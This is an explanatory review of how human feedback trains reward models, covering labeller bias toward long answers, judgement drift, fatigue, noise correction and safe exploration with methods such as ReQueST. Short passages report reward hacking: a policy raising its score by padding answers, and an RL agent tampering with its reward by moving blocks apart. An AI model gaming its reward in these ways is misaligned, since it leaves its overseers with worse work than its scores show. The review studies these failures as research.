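Errors that labellers share can make answers worse, because the policy can keep pushing in the same wrong direction. Suppose labellers favour long answers, so the reward model learns to add one point per 100 words to an answer's true quality. If every 100 words beyond the first 300 make the answer half a point worse for the reader, adding them still raises its score by half a point.

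Length is a realistic example. When half the training labels were reversed, they carried no information about quality, but Wu's model still tended to score longer answers higher. Yang and colleagues found signs that experts also tend to favour longer answers. Individual lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. Pooling their choices on each task closely recovered the intended order of quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match.

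But the better documents were usually also longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. This doesn't prove bias, because a longer legal document may really be better if it covers more exceptions. But a reward model trained on those choices could score well by rewarding length.

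The model that scored the picks in Wu's test was trained on HH-RLHF's labels, which people often dispute, so its score is only a proxy for quality. The test also selected among finished answers, which is a milder form of optimization than reinforcement learning, where a policy can discover new ways to exploit the reward model.

### Wrong assumptions about how people judge

Labels can also mislead when people make no mistakes, because the reward model may misinterpret what their answers mean. The standard assumption is that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part in the task, it is

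$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $R$ is the total reward in the clip and $V$ is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, and both clips start with the van five steps away. In clip $A$ the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip $B$ it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose between them at random. Clip $A$ has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and clip $B$ has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. With regret in place of total reward, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% of people choose $A$.

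Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned the rules and rewards of a grid-based delivery game. Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. It gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for total reward, which still left much of their behavior unexplained.

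The regret model helped most when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, its rewards led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model's, and with about 180 or more, both models' rewards always did. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs its rewards led to worse driving than random moves.

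Judging by outcomes can also hide information that judging by decisions reveals. In another of their examples, a gamble pays either 11 points or −10 with equal chances, and declining it pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who judges only the outcomes, without error, prefers winning to declining and declining to losing in both cases, so no number of their labels would show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret gives different answers in the two cases. Some inconsistency in the outcome-based answers would also help, because the frequency of each answer would indicate how much the outcomes differ in value.

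The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is easier in a grid game than in surgery. It also assumes that they imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people may instead imagine what the particular system can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is better than a long detour only if the car drives well enough. A labeller who overestimates the car may therefore teach it to take the cliff road when it should take the detour.

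To test whether such beliefs affect answers, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who saw the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who saw good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Attention checks excluded 113 of the 259 participants. The analysis then covered 46 people per group and used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

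The cost of wrong beliefs comes from a separate simulation. A program compared routes across a grid with a cliff, assuming that the system would make a certain share of its moves at random. The table gives the average reward after training:

| Labeller's assumption | System makes no random moves | System makes half its moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.9 | −8.5 |
| Half of moves random | 3.5 | −7.4 |

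In both columns, the correct belief led to the better result. The pattern did not hold when 10% of the system's moves were random. In that case, a labeller who assumed none were random did better than one who knew the true figure. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour.

A person may prefer cautious driving because they value safety or because they distrust the car. The label is the same in both cases, but only the first reason would still apply to a better car.

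### Correcting for errors in training

If the error rate is known, software can undo its effect. With a share $\epsilon$ of labels reversed at random, an observed preference $q$ corresponds to a true preference of

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

If 20% of answers are reversed, an observed preference of 77% corresponds to an original preference of $(0.77 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.95$. Noise-robust losses build this kind of correction into training. Christiano and colleagues used a simple version when they allowed for random answers.

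The correction fails if the noise differs from what it assumes. If 77% of people really prefer $A$ and nobody answered by mistake, the same formula shrinks the 23% who disagree to 5%. Wu objects that many robust methods assume an error pattern that software can identify, while real errors depend on the wording, the context and the pair being compared. RIME, the error-correcting method that Li and colleagues tested, performed poorly, which supports this objection.

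Some real data supports cleaning the labels before training. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested large reward models on a set of difficult comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on three older datasets of human labels, including HH-RLHF, scored below 60%, while a model of the same type trained on HelpSteer2, which has cleaner labels, scored above 80%. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the difference.

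However, cleaning takes a lot of work and discards data. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks. Agreement on helpfulness (kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but the project excluded about half of its annotations.

### Changing the question or the labeller

Letting people declare a tie can reduce noise, but annotators use this option very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. They may have missed real differences or been less careful.

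Wang and colleagues removed the tie option for their 2024 dataset to make annotators compare answers more carefully. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so recording ties would have discarded useful information. In the other cases, the forced choices mostly cancelled out, so forcing a choice works best when several people judge each pair.

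Asking how strong a preference is may help more, since people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people answered again after three days and chose the same side for 73.9% of strong preferences but 58.6% of slight ones. Wang and colleagues raised a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7% by multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3.

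But how strong a preference people report can depend on who hired them. In the larger 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one company mostly gave firm judgements, while annotators from another, who worked on non-English conversations, hedged more. The companies may train people differently, or the non-English requests may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

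Another option is to teach people to answer as the reward model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this in the delivery game, mostly with nine or ten people per group. Participants who learned to calculate total reward or regret gave answers that fitted the taught rule significantly better. But the answers based on total reward led to worse learned rewards than the untrained group's answers, probably because total reward leaves out information that regret contains. When people learned a rule in one game and then labelled another, only the total-reward training changed their answers significantly, possibly because calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

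Changing the question is easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly, but statistically significantly, towards judging paths by total reward. Asking about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to direct attention to outcomes significantly moved answers towards judging decisions instead. So the wording of a question can change the learned reward in ways the question's author didn't intend.

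All of these participants had learned the game's true reward beforehand, so the experiments tested how people express a goal they already know. In a real task, labellers also have to be taught what the goal is, and this training can turn independent mistakes into shared ones. If the instructions put too much weight on thoroughness, for example, well-trained labellers will agree with each other more, but they will all favour padded answers.

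### Keeping the disagreement

When people differ in taste, the label can record the minority's votes instead of discarding them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of votes as the label, so an answer preferred by three people out of four gets 0.75 instead of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, while training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap.

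A single average still can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the people love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, using every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. This improved the models' ability to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the labels came from real people, this is stronger evidence than a simulation with invented groups of users.

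If an answer is known to be disputed, the policy could ask the user what they want, which suits a vague request, or adapt to each user, which requires labels from that user.

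## Does human judgement drift while the reward is being learned?

Even one user's labels can conflict, because people may judge the same behaviour differently in the first week and the eighth. This drift does a different kind of damage from random mistakes. Suppose a household robot can clear a table quickly or carefully. Its owner prefers the quick version 70% of the time in the first half of training. Then a glass breaks, and the owner prefers the quick version only 30% of the time in the second half. The pooled labels favour each version 50% of the time.

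Under the Bradley–Terry model, 70% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of speed, 30% to the same gap in favour of care, and 50% to no gap. The reward model therefore learns that the owner is indifferent between speed and care, although the owner never was.

Random mistakes in labelling usually only weaken the learned preference, but drift can make it the opposite of what the person now wants. If two thirds of the labels were given before the glass broke, 57% of all labels favour speed, so the robot keeps hurrying after its owner has come to dislike hurrying. Asking most questions early in training, as Christiano and colleagues planned, makes this more likely.

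The right response depends on why the judgement changed:

| Cause | What changes | Which labels to trust more |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Attention falls during a session | Earlier ones |
| Growing skill | The labeller notices more | Later ones |
| Criteria that form during grading | The labeller works out what matters | Later ones |
| Boredom | The same behaviour pleases less when repeated | Both, if the reward model knows what came before |
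| Rising standards | Behaviour that once earned praise no longer does | Both, if the software only compares judgements made close together |
| No settled opinion | Answers vary without a trend | Neither |

### Five months with Cobot

In May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs began training a software agent on feedback from an online community. LambdaMOO was a text-based world where people moved between rooms, chatted and typed commands such as "hug". The agent, Cobot, had been in its busiest room since the previous September, answering questions and reporting who talked to whom. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened when the researchers let the agent act without being asked.

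Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic like sports or politics, commenting on the mood of the room or introducing two users to each other. It could also start a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agreed with a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" joined in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and the software also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of whoever was in the room, which limited the influence of any one enthusiastic user.

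Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users (218) responded 20 times or fewer, and for most of them Cobot learned no clear preference. It did learn the preferences of its most active users. User M, who responded 594 times, liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time. For User S, who responded 69 times, it chose social commentary 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had picked actions at random.

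However, the average reward fell over time, which by the usual measure meant the training was failing. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the novelty wore off and actions that had once amused people began to irritate them. This fitted the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO, but they admit it is difficult to quantify. The other is that satisfied users stopped responding. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. This evidence is more direct, but it comes from two people, and users who had lost interest in training Cobot would also have given less feedback.

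If users respond less often over time, the average reward per action can fall even as a larger share of their responses is positive. Suppose users respond to 30% of actions at first, and 60% of the responses are rewards (+1) and 40% are punishments (−1). The average reward per action is $0.3 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.06$. Later they respond to only 5% of actions, but 90% of the responses are rewards. The average is now $0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.04$, a third lower. Queries that require an answer avoid this problem.

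Some boredom may reflect a stable preference for variety rather than drift. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated the same one. Cobot could learn this preference because its software recorded whether it had used a roll call's text before. A reward model that scored each action in isolation could not account for a user praising the first roll call and punishing the fifth.

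### Standards that change with the learner's skill

People don't always give less feedback as training goes on. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. Participants said in interviews that they had responded more once they realised their feedback was helping.

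Differences in setting probably explain much of the contrast with Cobot. Sophie's teachers had a definite goal, a short session and payment that depended on the result, while Cobot's users had none of these. In either case, the amount of feedback is a poor measure of how well the policy performs.

Sophie's teachers also gave mostly positive rewards, about 70% overall. Most leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage it. If teachers praise a beginner for trying and later expect results, they can reward an action early in training and punish the same action later.

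*Pref-GUIDE* proposes that people's standards rise while they score a system live. To test this, the researchers used an image model to place similar recordings near each other on a map, then coloured each one by its score. In tasks that needed longer exploration, similar recordings often had very different scores. This shows that the feedback was inconsistent, but ordinary noise could produce the same map, so it is only weak evidence that standards rose.

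Standards may also shift because bad behaviour becomes rare. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues showing that how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. A labeller who has stopped seeing the robot fall might start to treat a stumble as a serious failure.

Direct comparisons give some protection against rising standards. Suppose a labeller would rate two clips 7 and 6 out of 10 in the first hour, but 5 and 4 in the third. A direct comparison gives the same answer both times, because the first clip stays one point ahead. But software that compares ratings from different hours can rank the worse clip higher, because its early 6 beats the better clip's late 5. Direct comparisons can still change if the labeller begins to care more about safety than speed.

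### Criteria that form during grading

People may not know what they want until they have seen some output. Researchers coined the term "criteria drift" for this in 2024, after watching nine software practitioners grade a language model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its answers as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic checks. They had to grade answers to discover the criteria they needed for grading.

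Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two, for example, had rejected every answer that included anything other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of these two twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency test would have counted this as a stable judgement, although the person's opinion had changed.

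The practitioners used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubted this, because the criteria had changed in response to the particular answers the model gave. In reward learning, the policy keeps producing new behaviour, so people may always have something new to react to.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found criteria drift among experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the request, then again after seeing a language model's answer. The criteria changed between the two stages and became more alike across groups, because everyone was now writing about features of the answer.

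This could make labellers agree more while they overlook the same things. If every answer to a question about diet ignores food allergies, labellers who judge by what is on the screen may not think of allergies either. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts often wrote their criteria as soon as they had read the request, so a project could collect criteria before showing anyone an answer. It could also have people relabel their first batch once their criteria have settled, which would be a small amount of work compared with the harm of training on labels they no longer agree with.

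### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Some answers change even though the person never had a view on the question. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels for language models have the same problem. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Constructed preferences still contain some information about what the person cares about.

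Their most striking example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied with a standard greeting and an offer of help. One person rated this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the inconsistent cases they examined as non-attitudes. This figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because they had selected the cases for being inconsistent. They started with 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, about one in five. In 44 of these, the request, the answer and the model were identical. They labelled 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in carrying out the task and one as a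 real opinion that was still forming.

The classification also depends on judging the content. A greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, so clashing scores count as non-attitudes. Clashing scores for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model count as constructed preferences, because someone could see the answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the person was thinking, and carelessness could explain some cases in either group.

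Removing inconsistent people can change the results. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

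### Do labellers get tired?

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over a training round and seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

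The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labelling with little thought.

Runs also occur by chance, however, and their expected length depends on how often each label occurs. If the labels come in random order and label $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, the average run length is about

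$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

The finished dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. With that mix, runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets even if students never repeated a label out of habit. With a mix of 10%, 30% and 60%, the average would be 1.85. The longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets, or from students using one label more often.

Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the gaps between labels were longest in the later batches, which also overlapped with tests and the end of the semester, so the data can't separate the effects of tiredness, exam pressure and drift between sessions. Working quickly doesn't seem to have caused the disagreements, since the students spent about as long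 on tweets they disagreed on as on those they agreed on.

In other tasks, people's performance can fall within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the attention checks. They chose these nine because of the drop, so the result shows that attention checks can miss a decline, but not how common such declines are.

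Zamaraeva and colleagues found much less change. Two of the researchers each judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. The software showed each of them 80 early items again without saying which items were repeats. One researcher gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the other to 84%. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it, so neither researcher's labels on the repeats shifted much toward or away from "annoying" overall.

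But the repeats came later in the same batch as the originals, so they couldn't reveal a change between batches. There were signs of such a change. The second researcher found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate for the first researcher, who also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, was the same in both batches but rose in a later set. To catch this kind of drift, researchers would have to label the hidden repeats on a different day from the originals.

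Working conditions might shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes which answers people reward, for example by making immediate emotional validation more appealing. Suppose rested labellers prefer practical advice to a soothing reply 60% of the time, and stressed labellers 30% of the time. If each group provides half the labels, 45% favour the practical advice, so the reward model learns to score the soothing reply higher.

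This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and no experiment has yet shown the effect in preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not those who compare chatbot answers. Testing the idea would require records of breaks, workload and earlier assignments, which preference datasets usually lack.

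### How to detect drift

The most direct way to check for drift is to ask the same person the same question again, but researchers rarely do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 reported this kind of check.

When researchers do check for drift, the results vary with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their scores moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, two people scored texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores. They may have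 come to understand the task in the same way. However, the researchers had chosen many of the texts because the first scores clashed, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt even if the raters' understanding hasn't changed.

The share of repeated answers that stay the same can't identify drift by itself, because an uncertain person changes answers anyway. The direction of the changes is more informative. The table returns to the robot's owner and assumes that the two answers are independent, given the owner's preference at the time:

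| First and second answer | Preference stays at 70% for speed | Preference moves from 70% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Same both times | 58% | 42% |
| Speed, then care | 21% | 49% |
| Care, then speed | 21% | 9% |

With 80 repeats, an owner whose view was stable would switch about 17 times in each direction. An owner whose view had changed would switch about 39 times towards care and 7 times towards speed, an imbalance unlikely to arise by chance.

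*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that repeating questions takes time and money, and that the longer job can itself make people careless or lower their standards. People may also remember their first answer if the repeat comes too soon. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) limits the number of repeats by having people label one set of texts before the main task and the same set again afterwards.

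Fixed anchor items do a similar job for a group. Everyone judges the same few clips at regular intervals, and the software tracks the average answers. This is especially useful in reward learning because the policy's behaviour changes during training. If answers to new clips become less consistent, the clips may have become harder or the people may have changed. If answers to the anchors also change, the people have changed. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, a gap opened between the crowd and the program late in training, and anchors could have helped explain it.

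Every label needs a timestamp, an anonymous code for the labeller and a record of which version of the policy produced the clips. Without these, researchers cannot tell later whether a shift in judgement followed a long session, a new instruction or a change in the robot's behaviour.

### How to train on judgements that change

The simplest remedy is to give older labels less weight. If a label's weight halves with every $h$ labels that follow it, a label of age $a$ has the weight

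$$w = 2^{-a/h}$$

Suppose the owner gives 1,000 labels, and their preference for speed falls from 70% to 30% after the first 500. With equal weights, the estimated preference is 50%. With a half-life of $h = 250$ labels it is 38%, and with $h = 100$ it is 31%. But weighting recent labels more heavily also makes the estimate less precise. It is about as precise as an estimate from 640 equally weighted labels when $h = 250$, and from 290 when $h = 100$. If the owner's preference hadn't changed, the weighting would reduce precision for no benefit. If fatigue had caused the change in the labels, the weighting would favour the worst ones.

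Another option is to make the reward depend on time. A basic version adds a gradual change to a fixed reward:

$$R_t(A) = R_0(A) + t \, D(A)$$

Here $R_0(A)$ is the reward of clip $A$ at the start and $D(A)$ is how fast it changes. Training can penalise large values of $D$, so that the fitted reward changes over time only when many labels support it. All the labels then help to estimate the stable part of the reward. If $D$ is the same for every clip, it cancels out when two clips are compared, so comparisons can't reveal a general rise in standards. A straight line would fit the broken glass example badly, because that change was sudden.

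When preferences change suddenly, the system has to keep asking for feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for an agent whose user switches preferences a limited number of times. The proof's example has two possible actions, and the right one changes once at a random moment. An agent that never uses feedback on its actions can only guess when the change will come, and even the best guess is wrong in about a quarter of the rounds on average, whereas an agent that updates after its first mistake makes about one mistake in total.

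The proof assumes that feedback identifies the right action, but a real person's unexpected answer could be a slip. Suppose the owner either still chooses the faster option 70% of the time or now chooses it only 30% of the time. If the preference has changed, it takes about nine answers on average before the evidence favours a change by 20 to 1. Waiting for more answers reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a change, but it also means acting on an outdated preference for longer.

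Mou and colleagues model changes in how reliable people are, rather than in what they prefer. Their system either uses its own prediction or passes the case to an expert, depending partly on how often the expert has been right recently. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed, it made better decisions than systems that did not account for time. This method is hard to apply to reward learning because it requires knowing which of the expert's earlier answers were correct. For preferences, the closest substitute for correct answers would be the answers a person gave to a set of anchor items when rested and still endorses.

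All these methods require deciding whether a person's earlier or later judgement counts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for moral preferences, which researchers often collect in a single session and then treat as fixed. If someone changes their mind about who should get a scarce medical treatment after learning more about the patients, averaging the old and new answers preserves a mistake they have already corrected. A fixed reward is then the wrong target, however accurately the model learns it. But if they change their answer because it is late and they want to go home, the learned reward should not follow the change.

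The labels look the same in both cases, so the software has to ask again, preferably on another day. It could show the person their earlier and later answers to the same query, with the reasons for each, and let them choose between the two behaviours again. The new choice is better evidence than an explanation, because most people in Wu's experiment did not notice when they were defending an answer they had rejected.

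## What changes when the task is physical and mistakes do damage?

People can judge an old recording of a robot again later, but making a new one requires the robot to act in real time. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a drone to fly loops by training a policy for 30 million steps in a simulator. The real drone takes 50 commands a second, so the same practice in the air would take about 167 hours, not counting battery changes and repairs. The whole session in the simulator took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the time a person spent answering queries.

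Robots that handle objects also need someone to reset the scene. Torne and colleagues had people compare recorded attempts at four tasks on a real robot arm. They recorded between 128 and 400 attempts per task, with the objects starting in different positions. Their final comparison of five methods took another 400 attempts, 20 per method on each task.

Camera footage doesn't show everything that matters. Merk and colleagues point out that a viewer can judge the shape of a drone's path but not its energy use or exact rotation speed, and that the judgement depends on the viewpoint. A labeller could therefore prefer a manoeuvre that wears out the motors.

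The hardest problem is avoiding harm during learning, which researchers call safe exploration. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent discovers that an action is harmful by trying it, so a car would have to drive off a cliff to learn not to. Asking people doesn't solve this, because the standard learning loop shows them clips of what the policy has already done. Kim and colleagues warn that this loop may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour early in training.

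### Asking about behaviour that never happened

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation", is the main proposal for asking before acting. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced it. It has four steps:

1. Learn a world model. Software trains on recordings of the environment until it can predict what happens after each action. The recordings can come from people who act safely.
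2. Imagine clips. The software searches for action sequences whose predicted results would be useful to ask about.
3. Ask people. They score the imagined clips, and the reward model trains on their scores. The second and third steps repeat until the people are satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
4. Deploy. At each moment, the software imagines many possible action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning of it and plans again.

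Reddy and colleagues look for four kinds of clip: those on which several reward models disagree, those unlike anything people have scored so far, those with a very high predicted reward, and those with a very low one. The high-reward clips give people a chance to catch bad behaviour that the reward model overrates, and the low-reward clips add examples of danger.

A search for useful clips can produce impossible ones, so the software also considers how realistic each clip is. It maximises

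$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ is the usefulness of clip $\tau$, $p(\tau)$ is its probability according to the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. Suppose a clip of a car passing through a wall has a usefulness of 5 and a log-probability of −10, while a clip of a car sliding onto grass has 3 and −2. With $\lambda = 0$ the software picks the impossible clip. With any $\lambda$ above 0.25 it picks the grass.

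The best setting for realism depends on the task. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic clips worked best. In a simple navigation task, the clips had to be allowed to show places the software could not realistically reach from the training start. That task had a trap far from where training began but close to where the final test began. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the deployed system never entered the trap. Systems that learned from clips of their own behaviour never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. However, a simulated teacher gave all the answers.

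### ReQueST with human data

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated teacher with paid contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena seen in first person. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the player stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the player could fall off the edge.

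Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to look around thoroughly while avoiding danger. Their 160 hours of work produced 15,000 recordings for the world model. Scoring clips generated by the world model took only another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the player approached an apple and went below zero near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The other 200 were ones that the first reward model had scored very high or very low.

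In the version with the edge, the finished system collected about two of the three apples. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the true reward collected all three, but fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors recording data for the world model. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with accidents and repeated the whole procedure, the final system was about as safe as before, which suggests the system didn't need to see accidents to learn to avoid them.

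Two out of three apples is a modest result, because a system that moved at random collected one, although the random system fell off in about half of its attempts. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best strategy under the learned reward would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that added 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That pattern meant that the player had been next to an apple that then vanished, presumably because the player had eaten it. The rule depends on knowing how this game represents success, and a similar rule could reward a mistake in a kitchen, where a plate that suddenly disappears from view may have fallen on the floor.

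Simpler labels didn't remove the need for the rule. When contractors just marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the system ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed anyone eating one.

In another version of the arena, the danger was that an agent would tamper with its reward. The standard algorithm's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and it learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's reward came from the contractors' curves, so moving the blocks couldn't raise it, and it was the only system that could do the task.

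### From a simulated arena to a real room

The "real" environment in this study was a simulation, so a contractor's fall did no damage and a new attempt began immediately. If a physical scene took 30 seconds to reset, resetting it for 15,000 recordings would take 125 hours. More than 90% of the human time already went into the world model rather than the reward. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing the world model for several tasks, which would spread that time across them.

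Twenty people could share the exploration because anyone can walk around an arena, but Rahtz and colleagues note that few people can fly a helicopter safely. They also note that some accidents happen without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so recordings of safe behaviour contain nothing close to the accident. Practising with plastic cups might help, if the world model can apply what it learns to porcelain ones.

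Four years later, the closest successor to ReQueST still uses a racing game. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) objects that people have to wait while ReQueST searches for clips. In its method, a person drives inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately has some accidents. The software cuts the drive into clips and asks whether each clip in a pair is safe. It asks which clip the person prefers only if the person says both are safe.

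The reason for a choice affects the label. In one example, a clip chosen because the other is unsafe gets a label of 1, and a clip chosen for any other reason gets 0.75. Training therefore gives safety more weight than speed. If both clips are unsafe, the software records a tie, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a crash. Using several safety reasons, ranked by danger, reduces this problem, but the designer has to choose the ranking.

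In tests with real users, letting a person generate the clips greatly reduced the computing needed. Giving safety reasons could make the driving safer, but sometimes reduced performance. Kazantzidis and colleagues could not have used a simulated teacher for this, because the game's true reward isn't defined for scenes that a world model generates.

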